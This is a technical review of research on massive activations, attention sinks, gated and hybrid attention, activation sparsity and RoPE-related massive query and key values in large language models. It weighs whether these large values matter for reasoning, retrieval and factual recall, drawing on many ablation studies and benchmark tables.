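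Qiu and colleagues introduced gating to this debate in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025). In their standard model, the feed-forward block of layer 6 produced massive activations that persisted through later layers. With gates, activations stayed small in early layers and grew only gradually. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) summarises their figures for a 15-billion-weight model. Separate gates for each head cut the average largest activation from about 1,053 to 94 and the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. A single gate shared by all heads also shrank the activations, but the first token still received 30.1% of the attention.

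The gate has to respond to the text to suppress massive activations. In the models of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, a gate with a fixed value for each head left a maximum activation of 1,884, and gates that depended only on the token's position or identity did little better. This supports their view that a sink acts as a substitute for a gate, which the model stops using when it has an actual gate.

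Gates may also reduce the large gradients at sink tokens, which Chen and Yao think make massive activations grow. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), a gate shrinks each later token's contribution to the gradient at the sink, even if the attention weights stay the same. This is consistent with the paper's measurements on Pythia 410M, where gating reduced the attention on the first token, the gradients at that token's value vector and the massive activations.

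### Models that mix two kinds of attention

Several recent open models, including Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H, use ordinary attention in only a minority of their layers. The other layers use linear attention or a related method, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. In its basic form, the summary is a matrix $S_t$ that the model updates at each token:

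$$S_t = F_t S_{t-1} + \mathbf{k}_t^\top \mathbf{v}_t$$

Here $F_t$ controls how much of the old summary is kept, and the output is the query multiplied by $S_t$. This kind of layer has no softmax, so it doesn't have to distribute a fixed amount of attention across tokens.

Large activations still appear in these hybrid models, but in a different pattern. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced them through 24-layer models with two ordinary attention layers. At the main sink token, the largest value in each run of linear layers came immediately before the ordinary attention layer in at least 99.4% of cases, compared with 9.1% for a layer chosen at random. In one model, layer 11 added the value, and layer 12 attended heavily to that token and then cancelled the value. When eight of the 24 layers used ordinary attention,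 the values mostly stayed high from one ordinary attention layer to the next, as they do in Llama 2.

The same arrangement appeared in 12 open models with 1.2 billion to 397 billion weights. Between the peaks, the largest activation at the sink token averaged 245 to 413 in three Nemotron-H models but only 14 to 24 in four Qwen3.5 models.

Su and colleagues then zeroed the four largest activations of the first token before every ordinary attention layer in six small hybrids. The effect varied greatly between tasks:

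| Test | Intact | Zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 70.1% | 66.8% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 65.6% | 56.4% |
| SQuAD (answers found in a passage) | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| FDA (facts found in a document) | 45.4% | 15.3% |
| Finding a random identifier in a long text | 36.9% | 4.3% |
| WikiText perplexity | 11.6 | 20.1 |

The zeroing usually hurt the models' ability to find exact details in a text far more than it hurt their everyday knowledge. It was applied just before ordinary attention, the part of a hybrid best suited to such lookups. Su and colleagues ran a control in two of the hybrids, where zeroing four random channels instead changed little.

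They also tested how much of the damage comes from RMSNorm. After zeroing the values, they made RMSNorm divide by the vector's original length, so the remaining entries did not grow. In a hybrid with 340 million weights, average accuracy on four retrieval tests was 28.9% with the values intact, 4.5% after ordinary zeroing and 15.2% after zeroing with the original length. In a hybrid with 1.3 billion weights, the figures were 47.1%, 28.9% and 22.3%. The growth of the other entries therefore explains part of the damage in the smaller model but not in the larger one, where preventing it lowered accuracy further. Both models still scored well below their intact accuracy when that growth was prevented, so losing the large entries also does harm.

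Su and colleagues replaced the four values with each channel's average over all the tokens in the prompt, which lowered retrieval accuracy to 21.9% in both models. Most tokens have small values in those channels, so this replacement removed the peak. The mean replacement that did no harm in Llama 2 was different, because Sun, Chen and colleagues kept the peak at its usual size.

### Reasoning without activations in the thousands

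Models with nearly the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they can do. Su and colleagues trained two hybrid models, each with 340 million weights and one ordinary attention layer, and added a gate to that layer in one of them. The gate greatly reduced the large activations. Perplexity was 13.78 without the gate and 13.80 with it, but accuracy at finding a number in a long essay was 97.0% without it and 16.8% with it.

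This does not show that smaller activations harm retrieval. In hybrids with eight ordinary attention layers, adding a gate barely changed the score on the same test (99.4% and 98.2%). Scores on these tests also vary erratically between training runs. After Qiu and colleagues extended their models' context to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a set of long-text tests that mostly involve retrieval, and the ungated one scored 31.7. Still, the equal perplexity of the seven-billion-weight models does not show whether they would reason equally well.

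Better evidence on reasoning comes from Qwen3.5 27B, a hybrid with gates on its ordinary attention layers. Chen, Tian and colleagues measured its largest activation at only 167. Su and colleagues found that it solved 80.0% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and 98.2% of those in MATH-500, and correctly answered 77.8% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. These problems take many steps, so a model can reason well without activations in the thousands.

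Qwen3.5 27B may still depend on its large activations. Su and colleagues kept these activations large between one ordinary attention layer and the next, but did not test the model with them removed. In the six small hybrids, the same change had raised average retrieval accuracy from 35.3% to 37.1%. In Qwen3.5 27B, it left the AIME score unchanged and added one correct answer on MATH-500 and two on GPQA Diamond, too few to show any effect on reasoning.

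## Removing small activations in bulk

Setting four median-sized activations to zero does Llama 2 no harm. Work on activation sparsity, a technique meant to make models faster by setting large numbers of small activations to zero, gives better evidence of how many a model can lose. The percentage of activations set to zero is called the sparsity.

When a model multiplies a vector by a matrix, each entry of the vector multiplies one column of weights. If the entry is zero, the computer can skip that column. *ActTail* (2026) notes that this saves both arithmetic and moving weights from memory, and that moving weights takes most of the time when a model generates text one token at a time. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made models generate text up to 1.99 times as fast with 70% sparsity in the feed-forward blocks.

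### Which activations these methods remove

These methods zero entries of the vectors that a block multiplies by its weight matrices, not entries of the hidden state itself. In a feed-forward block, these vectors are the input (the hidden state after RMSNorm) and the intermediate vector, which $W_{\text{down}}$ maps back to the length of the hidden state.

Removing an input entry affects only the multiplications in that block, because the hidden state still carries the original value to later layers. The removal happens after RMSNorm, so the other entries do not grow as they do when an experimenter zeroes a massive activation. Removing an intermediate entry slightly reduces what the block adds to the hidden state.

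An intermediate entry can be close to zero at one token and among the largest at the next, so the methods choose which entries to keep at every token. The large entries they keep depend on the text, whereas massive activations are nearly constant across texts. Activation sparsity therefore shows how much a model depends on its small values but does not compare them with massive activations.

### Rules for choosing what to keep

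A fixed threshold keeps every entry above a certain magnitude. Engineers usually calibrate the threshold by running sample text through the model and choosing the cutoff that keeps the desired share of entries. A top-k rule keeps the $k$ entries with the largest magnitudes at each token. Either rule can take the weights into account by multiplying each entry's magnitude by the length of its weight column. The table shows an invented vector with six entries.

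| Entry | Magnitude | Length of weight column | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A magnitude threshold of 0.8 and a top-3 rule both keep entries 1, 2 and 3. If every value halves at the next token, the threshold keeps only entry 1, while the top-3 rule still keeps all three. Ranking by the product keeps entries 1, 2 and 5, because entry 5 is small but has large weights. If the weight columns are perpendicular, this reduces the output error from 46% to 25% of the output's length.

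TEAL, a 2024 method, set inputs to matrices throughout the model to zero when their magnitude fell below a threshold. *WINA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also took into account the length of the matrix column that each input multiplies. It proved that keeping the k highest-ranked inputs gives the smallest possible error for a single matrix with perpendicular columns. The columns of real matrices are not perpendicular, so WINA first transforms the model to make them perpendicular. At 65% sparsity, Llama 2 7B averaged 65.1% on eight commonsense tests with WINA and 61.1% with TEAL, compared with 69.7% when intact.

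Prox selects intermediate entries instead. It estimates their sizes with a 4-bit copy of the weights, then uses the original weights to compute only those that look large.

### How many a model can lose

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measured the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its accuracy. They averaged over nine tests, most of them multiple-choice and the rest short-answer. The results depend on the model and the vector.

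| Model | Intermediate vector | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 50% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 61% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66% | 54% |

The perplexity results are similar. When Liu and colleagues ranked the intermediate entries by their exact values, removing the smallest 70% raised perplexity by less than 3% in most models.

Models can lose so many entries because most of them are close to zero. In Qwen3 8B, the intermediate values roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. For an ideal Laplace distribution, Liu and colleagues calculate how much of the vector's squared length remains after removing the smallest fraction $p$ of entries:

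$$q(p) = \frac{1-p}{2}\left(a^2 + 2a + 2\right), \qquad a = -\log(1-p)$$

By this formula, the smallest 50% of entries hold 3% of the squared length, the smallest 70% hold 12% and the smallest 90% hold 40%. The squared length lost therefore grows much faster than the number of entries removed.

Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, report large losses on PIQA when they deactivate fewer than 20% of the neurons in Llama 3 8B, starting with those with the smallest outputs. Yet Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that TEAL at 40% sparsity lowered the same model's PIQA score only from 80.8% to 79.0%. The difference in method may partly explain the disagreement, since TEAL zeroes matrix inputs while Song and colleagues deactivate neurons based on their outputs.

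### Heavy removal in Gemma 4

Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data*, removed far more and tested the models on long answers. One was Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of 128 small feed-forward blocks, or experts, at each layer. Each expert has 704 intermediate entries, so a token has 5,632 per layer. Kim and Hwang call these entries channels, but they are not channels of the hidden state.

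The full model processed each prompt, and removal began only once it was writing its answer. Any massive activations at the first token of the prompt therefore stayed intact, so losing them cannot explain the failures that followed.

In their main comparison, they rank the entries by the size Prox estimates for each. An output-scaled variant multiplies this estimate by the length of the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ and by the weight the model gives the expert, to approximate how much the entry would add to the layer's output. They then apply either a calibrated threshold or top-k to the same score.

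The budget is the percentage of expert weights that the computer reads from memory. Estimating the scores uses some of those reads, so a 13% budget keeps fewer than 13% of the entries. The table gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about its answer. The intact model scores 79.9% on GPQA Diamond and 93.5% on IFEval.

| Test | Score | Threshold set for 13% | Top-k at 13% | Top-k at the threshold's actual reads |
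|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Prox | 6.1% | 51.0% | 24.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Output-scaled | 16.2% | 54.0% | 30.3% |
| IFEval | Prox | 3.5% | 45.8% | 16.5% |
| IFEval | Output-scaled | 23.1% | 63.6% | 34.0% |

At the 13% budget, top-k beats the thresholds by 38 to 45 percentage points. But the thresholds removed more than intended, partly because scores were smaller on the test answers than on the chat text used for calibration. When top-k reads no more than the threshold did, its lead shrinks to between 11 and 18 points, so more than half of the original gap comes from the difference in the amount removed.

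Accuracy depends on more than the amount read. With a Prox threshold set for 18%, Gemma 4 read only 13.3% on GPQA Diamond and scored 11.7%, while with top-k it read 13.5% and scored 56.3%. It answered each of the 198 questions four times, and 674 of the 792 answers with the threshold ran to the limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 145 with top-k. The model often repeated phrases until it reached the limit.

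Kim and Hwang traced the collapse to the threshold on intermediate entries, since replacing only Prox's separate threshold on inputs did not prevent it. Gemma 4 still scored zero on both tests when they kept the same number of entries for every token in a layer, equal to the threshold's average for that layer, so variation between tokens was not the cause. They could not tell whether the problem was how the threshold divided the kept entries among layers or how few it kept overall.

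Top-k does not always prevent collapse. With WINA's score and top-k at 20% of reads, Gemma 4 scored 40.9% on IFEval, and 53% of its answers reached the length limit. Kim and Hwang left out WINA's transformation of the weights, which may have put WINA at a disadvantage. Qwen3.5 35B, however, avoided collapse with a Prox threshold that limited reads to 9.1% of the expert weights, scoring 80.6% on GPQA Diamond, against 83.6% when intact.

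### Small alone but large together

Removing many small activations at once may harm a model even if removing any one of them does not. Suppose a method skips 5,200 of the 5,632 intermediate entries, and each skipped entry would have added a vector of length 0.01 to the hidden state. The sum of those vectors has a length of about 0.7 if they point in random directions and 52 if they all point the same way. Testing one entry at a time would show almost no effect in either case.

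Kim and Hwang tested the combined effect of the skipped entries by restoring part of it. Their own selector estimates the entries' total contribution and represents it with 32 directions per layer. On Gemma 4, at 18% of reads, adding this estimate raised IFEval accuracy by 11.6 points and reduced repetition, so the individually small values did matter in total.

In their best result, the selector kept an average of 98.1% of the intact models' accuracy across three models and three tests, at 17.8% of reads. It computed only about 12% of the intermediate entries exactly, but it approximated the rest instead of removing them. The result therefore shows that a model needs little precision in its small values, but it doesn't show that the model can work without them.

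Some selection methods directly limit how much of the output is lost in total. In *Sparse Brains are Also Adaptive Brains*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add up the output of all the neurons below a candidate threshold. They choose the highest threshold at which this sum averages no more than 20% of the length of the block's output, then adjust it as the model generates text. At about 50% sparsity, Llama 3 8B's score on BoolQ fell from 80.8% to 80.4%. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) also sets thresholds by how much they distort a block's output.

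Song and colleagues found in Phi-2 that deactivating neurons in earlier layers changes how much the neurons in later layers matter. The effects of separate removals therefore cannot just be added together, and a neuron that is dispensable in the intact model may become important once others are removed.

### Whether long reasoning fails first

Chen, Zhao and colleagues applied WINA to Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights, and tested several of its abilities. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, GSM8K contains multi-step school mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming. The last column shows how much of its above-chance score the model lost.

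| Test | Intact | 50% sparsity | 65% sparsity | Loss above guessing at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight commonsense tests | 74.4% | 73.5% | 71.6% | 7% |
| MMLU | 77.1% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 13% |
| GSM8K | 90.2% | 87.6% | 77.1% | 15% |
| HumanEval | 50.6% | 51.8% | 41.5% | 18% |

Scores fall more on mathematics and programming than on common sense, but the drop on GSM8K is barely larger than the drop on MMLU, which requires no written solution. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so its scores are less certain. At 50% sparsity, all the losses are small.

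Szatkowski and colleagues compared the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B with the Thinking version, which is trained to reason at length. The Thinking version tolerated sparsity slightly better on GSM8K but worse on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU. On MMLU-Redux, sparsity made its answers longer, and more of them exceeded the length limit. That part of the drop in its score may reflect the limit more than any loss of knowledge or reasoning.

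Short tests can still miss a failure in long answers. With Prox thresholds set for a 13% budget, Kim and Hwang found that OLMoE, a smaller mixture-of-experts model, kept 90% to 97% of its accuracy on five multiple-choice tests when the full model processed the prompt. Gemma 4 scored zero on long answers with thresholds set for the same budget. Because both the models and the tests differ, this comparison cannot separate the effect of answer length from that of the model.

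*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) finds a clearer contrast within one model, although it removes weights instead of activations. Removing 70% of Qwen3 8B's weights lowered its GSM8K score from 87.6% to 28.1%, while its recall of facts declined more gradually. In one example, the pruned model still wrote correct-looking arithmetic but left out a step of the problem.

Long reasoning can survive the removal of most small activations. With top-k selection by Prox's score at 28.5% of reads, which removes more than 70% of the intermediate entries, Gemma 4 scored 77.5% on GPQA Diamond and 93.9% on IFEval, close to the intact model's scores. Below that level, accuracy can drop abruptly. Gemma 4 scored 91.7% on IFEval with the Prox threshold set for 28%, but 11.3% with the threshold set for 18%.

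## Whether reasoning suffers more than other abilities

Zeroing the massive activations in Llama 2 ruins all of the model's abilities, so this test cannot show whether some abilities depend on those activations more than others. Milder interventions leave some abilities partly intact. Several of these interventions lower mathematics scores much more than scores on factual questions, which could mean that large values matter especially for reasoning.

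### What a specific effect would look like

A larger drop in mathematics does not by itself show that reasoning suffers more than other abilities, because errors accumulate over the steps of a solution. Suppose general damage lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 90%. Accuracy on one-step questions, such as recalling where a city is, then falls by nine points, while accuracy on ten-step problems falls from 90% to 35%.

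Evidence for a specific effect would need three things:

- Reasoning fails while fluency and factual recall stay close to normal, with each score compared to what guessing would give.
- Changing other activations by a similar amount does not produce the same pattern.
- Ideally, some other intervention does the reverse and harms recall while sparing reasoning.

Difficulty alone can't explain the reverse result, in which the one-step task fails before reasoning does. If reasoning fails first only because it takes more steps, no intervention should reverse that order. Neuropsychologists apply the same logic to brain injuries and call such a pair of results a double dissociation.

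A mathematics problem gives its numbers in the prompt, so a model that can no longer read the prompt will fail it even if its reasoning is unharmed. The comparison task should therefore require the same reading but no reasoning, to distinguish a loss of reading from a loss of reasoning.

### Disrupting the largest query and key values

The best-known evidence for a selective effect concerns massive values, the unusually large entries in query and key vectors, and not the massive activations in the hidden state. Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, find them by measuring how large each dimension of each attention head is over a whole text:

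$$M_{h,d} = \sqrt{\sum_{s} Q_{s,h,d}^2}$$

Here $Q_{s,h,d}$ is the query entry for token $s$ in dimension $d$ of head $h$. A dimension counts as massive if its $M_{h,d}$ is more than five times the average for that head. Each head in Llama 2 7B has 128 dimensions, so at most 25 can be massive. The same rule applies to keys. The massive dimensions appear at similar positions in many heads, but value vectors show no such pattern.

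To disrupt these values, Jin and colleagues replace the largest entry in each head with an average at each token of the prompt. For comparison, they separately replace the smallest entries. They stop once the model begins its answer, because they expected further changes to damage its basic ability to produce language.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of three models on two groups of tasks. Four tasks depend on information in the prompt:

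- GSM8K, the school mathematics problems described earlier.
- AQUA-RAT, algebra problems with five answer options.
- Passkey retrieval, in which the model has to repeat a number hidden among filler sentences such as "The grass is green."
- IMDB, in which the model labels a film review as positive or negative.

The other five measure recall of facts learned in training, using true-or-false statements or yes-or-no questions about cities, sports, art, technology and celebrities. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the disruption.

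| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| AQUA-RAT | 63.8 → 16.5 | 53.5 → 9.7 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
| Passkey, 128 tokens | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| Passkey, 1,024 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| IMDB | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Cities | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Sports | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
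| Art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Technology | 81.0 → 72.0 | 92.5 → 74.9 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
| Celebrities | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

Replacing the smallest entries changed scores by at most 2.7 points. Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values are crucial for understanding what is in the prompt and matter much less for retrieving stored facts. They draw a similar conclusion from comparing quantisation methods.

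### Reading the prompt or reasoning about it

These results do not show that reasoning suffers more than other abilities. Passkey retrieval requires no reasoning, yet it fell further than GSM8K in Gemma and Qwen, and almost to zero in all three models. A model that cannot repeat a six-digit number from a 128-token prompt is unlikely to pick out the right quantities in a word problem. The loss in mathematics could therefore come entirely from a failure to retrieve information from the question.

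Factual recall also suffered more than the raw scores suggest, because guessing earns 50% on every recall task. On art questions, Llama 3 8B fell from 93.5% to 64.0%, losing 68% of its score above guessing. Across the five tasks and three models, the average loss above guessing was about 44%, which is smaller than the 81% to 95% loss on GSM8K.

The disrupted models scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on IMDB, and every model ended below the 20% expected from guessing on AQUA-RAT. These scores mostly reflect whether the models gave an answer at all. Losing the ability to tell whether a review was favourable could not alone explain the IMDB scores, and the published examples show that the models often stopped doing the task. Gemma answered one review by offering to help brainstorm a movie idea, and Llama sometimes just wrote more of a review.

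Fluency also got worse. Perplexity in Llama 3 8B rose from 4.17 to 8.35 on GSM8K and from 8.38 to 112.61 on IMDB, while replacing small entries left it at 4.08 and 8.94. Its GSM8K answers became more repetitive, with the share of distinct two-word sequences falling from 0.776 to 0.489. This damage is much milder than the collapse after zeroing massive activations, but the result still does not meet the condition that fluency be preserved.

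Prompt length may also explain part of the difference between the two groups, since a statement about a city is one short sentence and a film review can run to hundreds of words. But accuracy also fell on short prompts, which suggests that length isn't the whole explanation. Jin and colleagues gave models problems such as "A > B, B > C, what is the relation between A and C?" with three answer options. Qwen2.5 7B fell from 77% to 3% and Mistral 7B from 59% to 12%. (The paper prints these as 0.77% and so on, apparently meaning fractions.) Both disrupted scores are well below the guessing rate of 33%, however, so the models may again have failed to give a usable answer.

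The strongest sign of a selective effect comes from prompts that contradict stored facts. For example, Jin and colleagues told the models that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States, counting the real-world answer as correct. Intact versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored about 50%, and the disrupted versions scored clearly higher. General damage would not normally improve a score, so the disruption seems to weaken the influence of the prompt relative to stored knowledge. But the models still needed the names of the city and the country from the prompt, so the disruption did not remove its influence entirely.

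This result is the closest in the study to a double dissociation, but it separates using the prompt from recalling facts, and neither of those is reasoning. It also agrees with results from the hybrid models of Su and colleagues, where zeroing the largest activations hurt retrieval from a text far more than everyday knowledge.

The control has the same weakness as the one for massive activations. Jin and colleagues varied the number of small entries from 1 to 20 per head and saw little effect, but they did not match the size of the disturbance.

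### Why position encoding might produce large values

Jin and colleagues attribute massive values to rotary position encoding, usually called RoPE, the method that most current open models use to represent the order of tokens. RoPE groups the entries of each query and key into pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. For a token at position $m$, it rotates pair $j$ by the angle $m\theta_j$, where

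$$\theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d}$$

and $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the distance between their tokens and not on where the two tokens are in the text.

The pairs rotate at very different speeds. In a head with 128 dimensions, the fastest pair turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token, while the slowest turns by 27 degrees over 4,096 tokens. A match between large entries in the slowest pair therefore adds nearly as much to the attention score between tokens 4,096 apart as between neighbours. Jin and colleagues find massive values in the slow pairs and argue that these dimensions represent meaning more than position.

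Several observations link the pattern to RoPE. Massive values appear in queries and keys, which RoPE rotates, but not in value vectors, which it does not. They appear in two matching groups, one in each half of a head's dimensions, as expected from the way RoPE pairs dimensions. They are present in Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Phi-3 models, which use RoPE, but absent from GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Jamba, which do not.

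The rotation does not create the large values, since they look much the same before and after it. They are also present from the first layer, whereas massive activations in the hidden state appear later in most models. Jin and colleagues infer that training with RoPE shapes the query and key weights. This is plausible, but the models without RoPE also differ in other ways. GPT-2 and OPT are older designs, and Jamba uses ordinary attention in only one of every eight layers. Comparing versions of the same model trained with and without RoPE would be more informative.

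### A model retrained without rotary encoding

A researcher made such a comparison in early 2026 with Llama 2 7B and a version that the company Sakana AI had retrained without RoPE. The retraining method, DroPE, removes RoPE from a finished model and then trains the model further to adapt. DroPE is meant to let models handle longer texts.

The retrained version still had massive values, but fewer. Over ten short texts, the average count fell from about 1,476 to 901 in the queries and from 1,497 to 1,332 in the keys. The model has 1,024 heads, so the query count fell from about 1.4 to 0.9 per head.

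Zeroing the massive dimensions raised perplexity from 1.30 to 1,508.5 in the original model and from 1.49 to 22.7 in the retrained one. Zeroing the same number of random dimensions had almost no effect on either model. The retrained model therefore depended far less on its massive values, although a 15-fold rise in perplexity is still serious damage.

In a second experiment, the researcher replaced the largest massive dimension in each head with an average and scored both models on four tasks:

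| Task | Trials | Llama 2 7B | Retrained without RoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 200 | 89.5% → 57.5% | 79.0% → 88.5% |
| Sports | 100 | 60.0% → 52.0% | 73.0% → 67.0% |
| IMDB | 100 | 44.0% → 5.0% | 30.0% → 15.0% |
| Passkey | 20 | 100% → 0% | 60.0% → 60.0% |

The original model lost passkey retrieval completely, as the three newer models had. The retrained version kept its score. If this holds up, massive values are not necessary for retrieving information from a prompt. A model trained with RoPE comes to rely on them, and further training without RoPE can remove much of that reliance. This fits the explanation that large values are by-products of design choices.

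However, the evidence is weak. A score of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, so the retrained model's passkey accuracy could have dropped substantially. That model was also much worse at the task when intact. On IMDB, both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing even when intact, possibly because the base Llama 2 7B has no training in following instructions.

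The baseline perplexity of 1.30 is also suspiciously low, since the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles is above 5. A perplexity of 1.30 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 77%. The test texts included passages from *Moby Dick* and *A Tale of Two Cities*, which the model may have memorised. If so, the rise in perplexity might largely reflect a reduced ability to recall memorised text, and it might be quite different on unfamiliar writing.

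After correcting for guessing, the contrast between prompt-based tasks and factual recall almost disappears in the original model, Llama 2 7B. Its score on cities fell from 39.5 points above guessing to 7.5, a loss of 81%. On sports it fell from 10 points above guessing to 2, a loss of 80%, though this percentage is very uncertain because the score started so close to guessing. The model therefore lost most of its measurable recall along with its retrieval, but none of the four tasks tested reasoning.

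### Two different averages

Replacing massive activations with their mean does no harm in Llama 2, while replacing massive values with a mean is almost as destructive as zeroing them. The two studies use different means, so these results don't show that massive activations are constants and that massive values carry information about the text.

Sun, Chen and colleagues replace each massive activation with its own average, which is about as large as the original. Jin and colleagues instead use the average of the entire query tensor, across every token, head and dimension. The tensor includes thousands of small positive and negative entries, so its average is probably close to zero.

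Suppose a query entry is always between 19 and 21, and the average over the whole tensor is 0.1. The method of Sun, Chen and colleagues would replace the entry with 20, which removes only its small variation. The method of Jin and colleagues would replace it with 0.1, which removes almost all of its value.

The other results fit this reading. In Llama 3 8B, GSM8K accuracy fell to 4.00% when the entries were replaced with the tensor average, 1.60% with zeros and 2.73% with the minimum value. In Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was between 14.3% and 15.2% with every replacement tested, including the maximum. The damage shows that the models need these entries to have roughly their usual values, but not that those values differ from one text to another.

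The softmax in attention depends only on differences between scores. If a key dimension had the same large value at every token, it would add the same amount to every score, apart from the effect of rotation, and removing it would change nothing. The large key entries therefore probably differ between tokens. They might still differ in the same way in every text, for example by separating the spike token from ordinary tokens so that a head can use it as an attention sink.

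One could distinguish these possibilities by replacing each large entry with its average over many texts, computed separately for each head, dimension and kind of token. If passkey retrieval still worked, massive values would be constants like massive activations, whereas failure would mean that they carry information about the prompt.

### Loosening the constant at the spike token

If massive activations work as constants, some of that constancy might limit a model. Shi and colleagues, who traced massive activations to a single emergence layer, argue that attention becomes too rigid because a spike token has nearly the same hidden state in every text. Their method, WeMask, zeroes some of the spike token's channels in the input to attention. It chooses the channels with the largest learned RMSNorm scale factors, and the mask rate is the share of channels it zeroes.

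They applied it to Qwen3 4B after fine-tuning the model on mathematics problems. With 30% of the channels masked, accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Without WeMask | With WeMask |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20.26% | 22.01% |
| AIME 2022–24 | 5.92% | 7.61% |
| MATH-500 | 43.00% | 43.70% |

This is an intervention and not just a correlation, but the effects are small. The gain on AIME is about one and a half problems out of 90, and the gains on both AIME and MATH-500 are smaller than the variation between runs. When Shi and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning instead, WeMask raised the AIME score from 7.40% to 9.27% and lowered the MATH-500 score from 43.67% to 43.47%.

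The GSM8K scores are strangely low. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B solves 95.41% of these problems when it can write up to 16,384 tokens. Shi and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, which is often too short for a worked solution. A gain of under two points may come from slightly more answers fitting within the limit rather than from better reasoning.

Scores also improved outside mathematics. At a mask rate of 10%, a version of the model fine-tuned on general instructions gained 0.6 points on MMLU, 0.4 on PIQA and 0.9 on ARC-Challenge. The largest gain was on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. The score rose from 66.22% to 74.00% at a mask rate of 70%. In Llama 3.1 8B, WeMask slightly lowered all five test scores unless the model was also fine-tuned with it.

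A comparison of masking methods is more useful for understanding what large activations do. For each test, Shi and colleagues masked the share of channels that had worked best for WeMask, which was half for PIQA and a tenth for ARC-Challenge. The last row shows the results of masking the whole vector.

| Channels zeroed at the spike token | PIQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.30% | 86.69% |
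| Largest learned scales (WeMask) | 81.03% | 87.54% |
| Random | 56.02% | 57.52% |
| Largest activations | 49.24% | 29.10% |
| All | 49.44% | 29.66% |

Zeroing the largest activations did as much damage as zeroing the whole vector. The model then scored near chance on both everyday physical tasks and school science, with no sign that one declined before the other. WeMask did not cause this damage, so the channels it removes probably do not include the main massive activations. Its small gains are therefore weak evidence of what those activations contribute to reasoning. Random masking may do harm because it sometimes removes a channel with a massive activation.

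Shi and colleagues applied WeMask to all the later layers for the general tests but to only one layer for mathematics. When it zeroed every channel, MMLU fell from 53.77% to 27.72%, close to guessing, while GSM8K stayed at about 20%. Because the interventions differed so much, these scores do not show that mathematical ability is more robust than general knowledge.

### The length of the hidden state

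The claim that large activity is a sign of reasoning rests mainly on work by Zhang and colleagues on the length of hidden-state vectors. That work is probably about something other than massive activations.

Part of the evidence is correlational. Across the layers of four models, vector length and the strength of supposed reasoning features had a rank correlation between 0.84 and 0.88, where 1 means that both put the layers in the same order. But both rise towards the end of the network, and any two quantities that grow with depth will correlate. Vector length correlated less strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token, at 0.52 to 0.67. Long vectors also tended to occur at words such as "if", "so" and "but", which structure an argument but are common in other writing too.

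Zhang and colleagues also ran an intervention in the last quarter of the layers, where they multiplied the longest hidden-state vectors by 0.1 and, for comparison, did the same to the vectors of random tokens. The table gives their results for Qwen3 8B when they shrank the vectors of about 1% of the tokens at each of these layers. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult logic and language tasks, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam.

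| Test | Intact | Longest vectors shrunk | Random vectors shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 61.83% | 25.00% | 33.33% |
| GSM8K | 95.91% | 83.78% | 89.52% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 84.67% | 51.84% | 75.17% |
| GPQA | 54.69% | 11.83% | 41.83% |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.11% | 50.87% | 58.02% |

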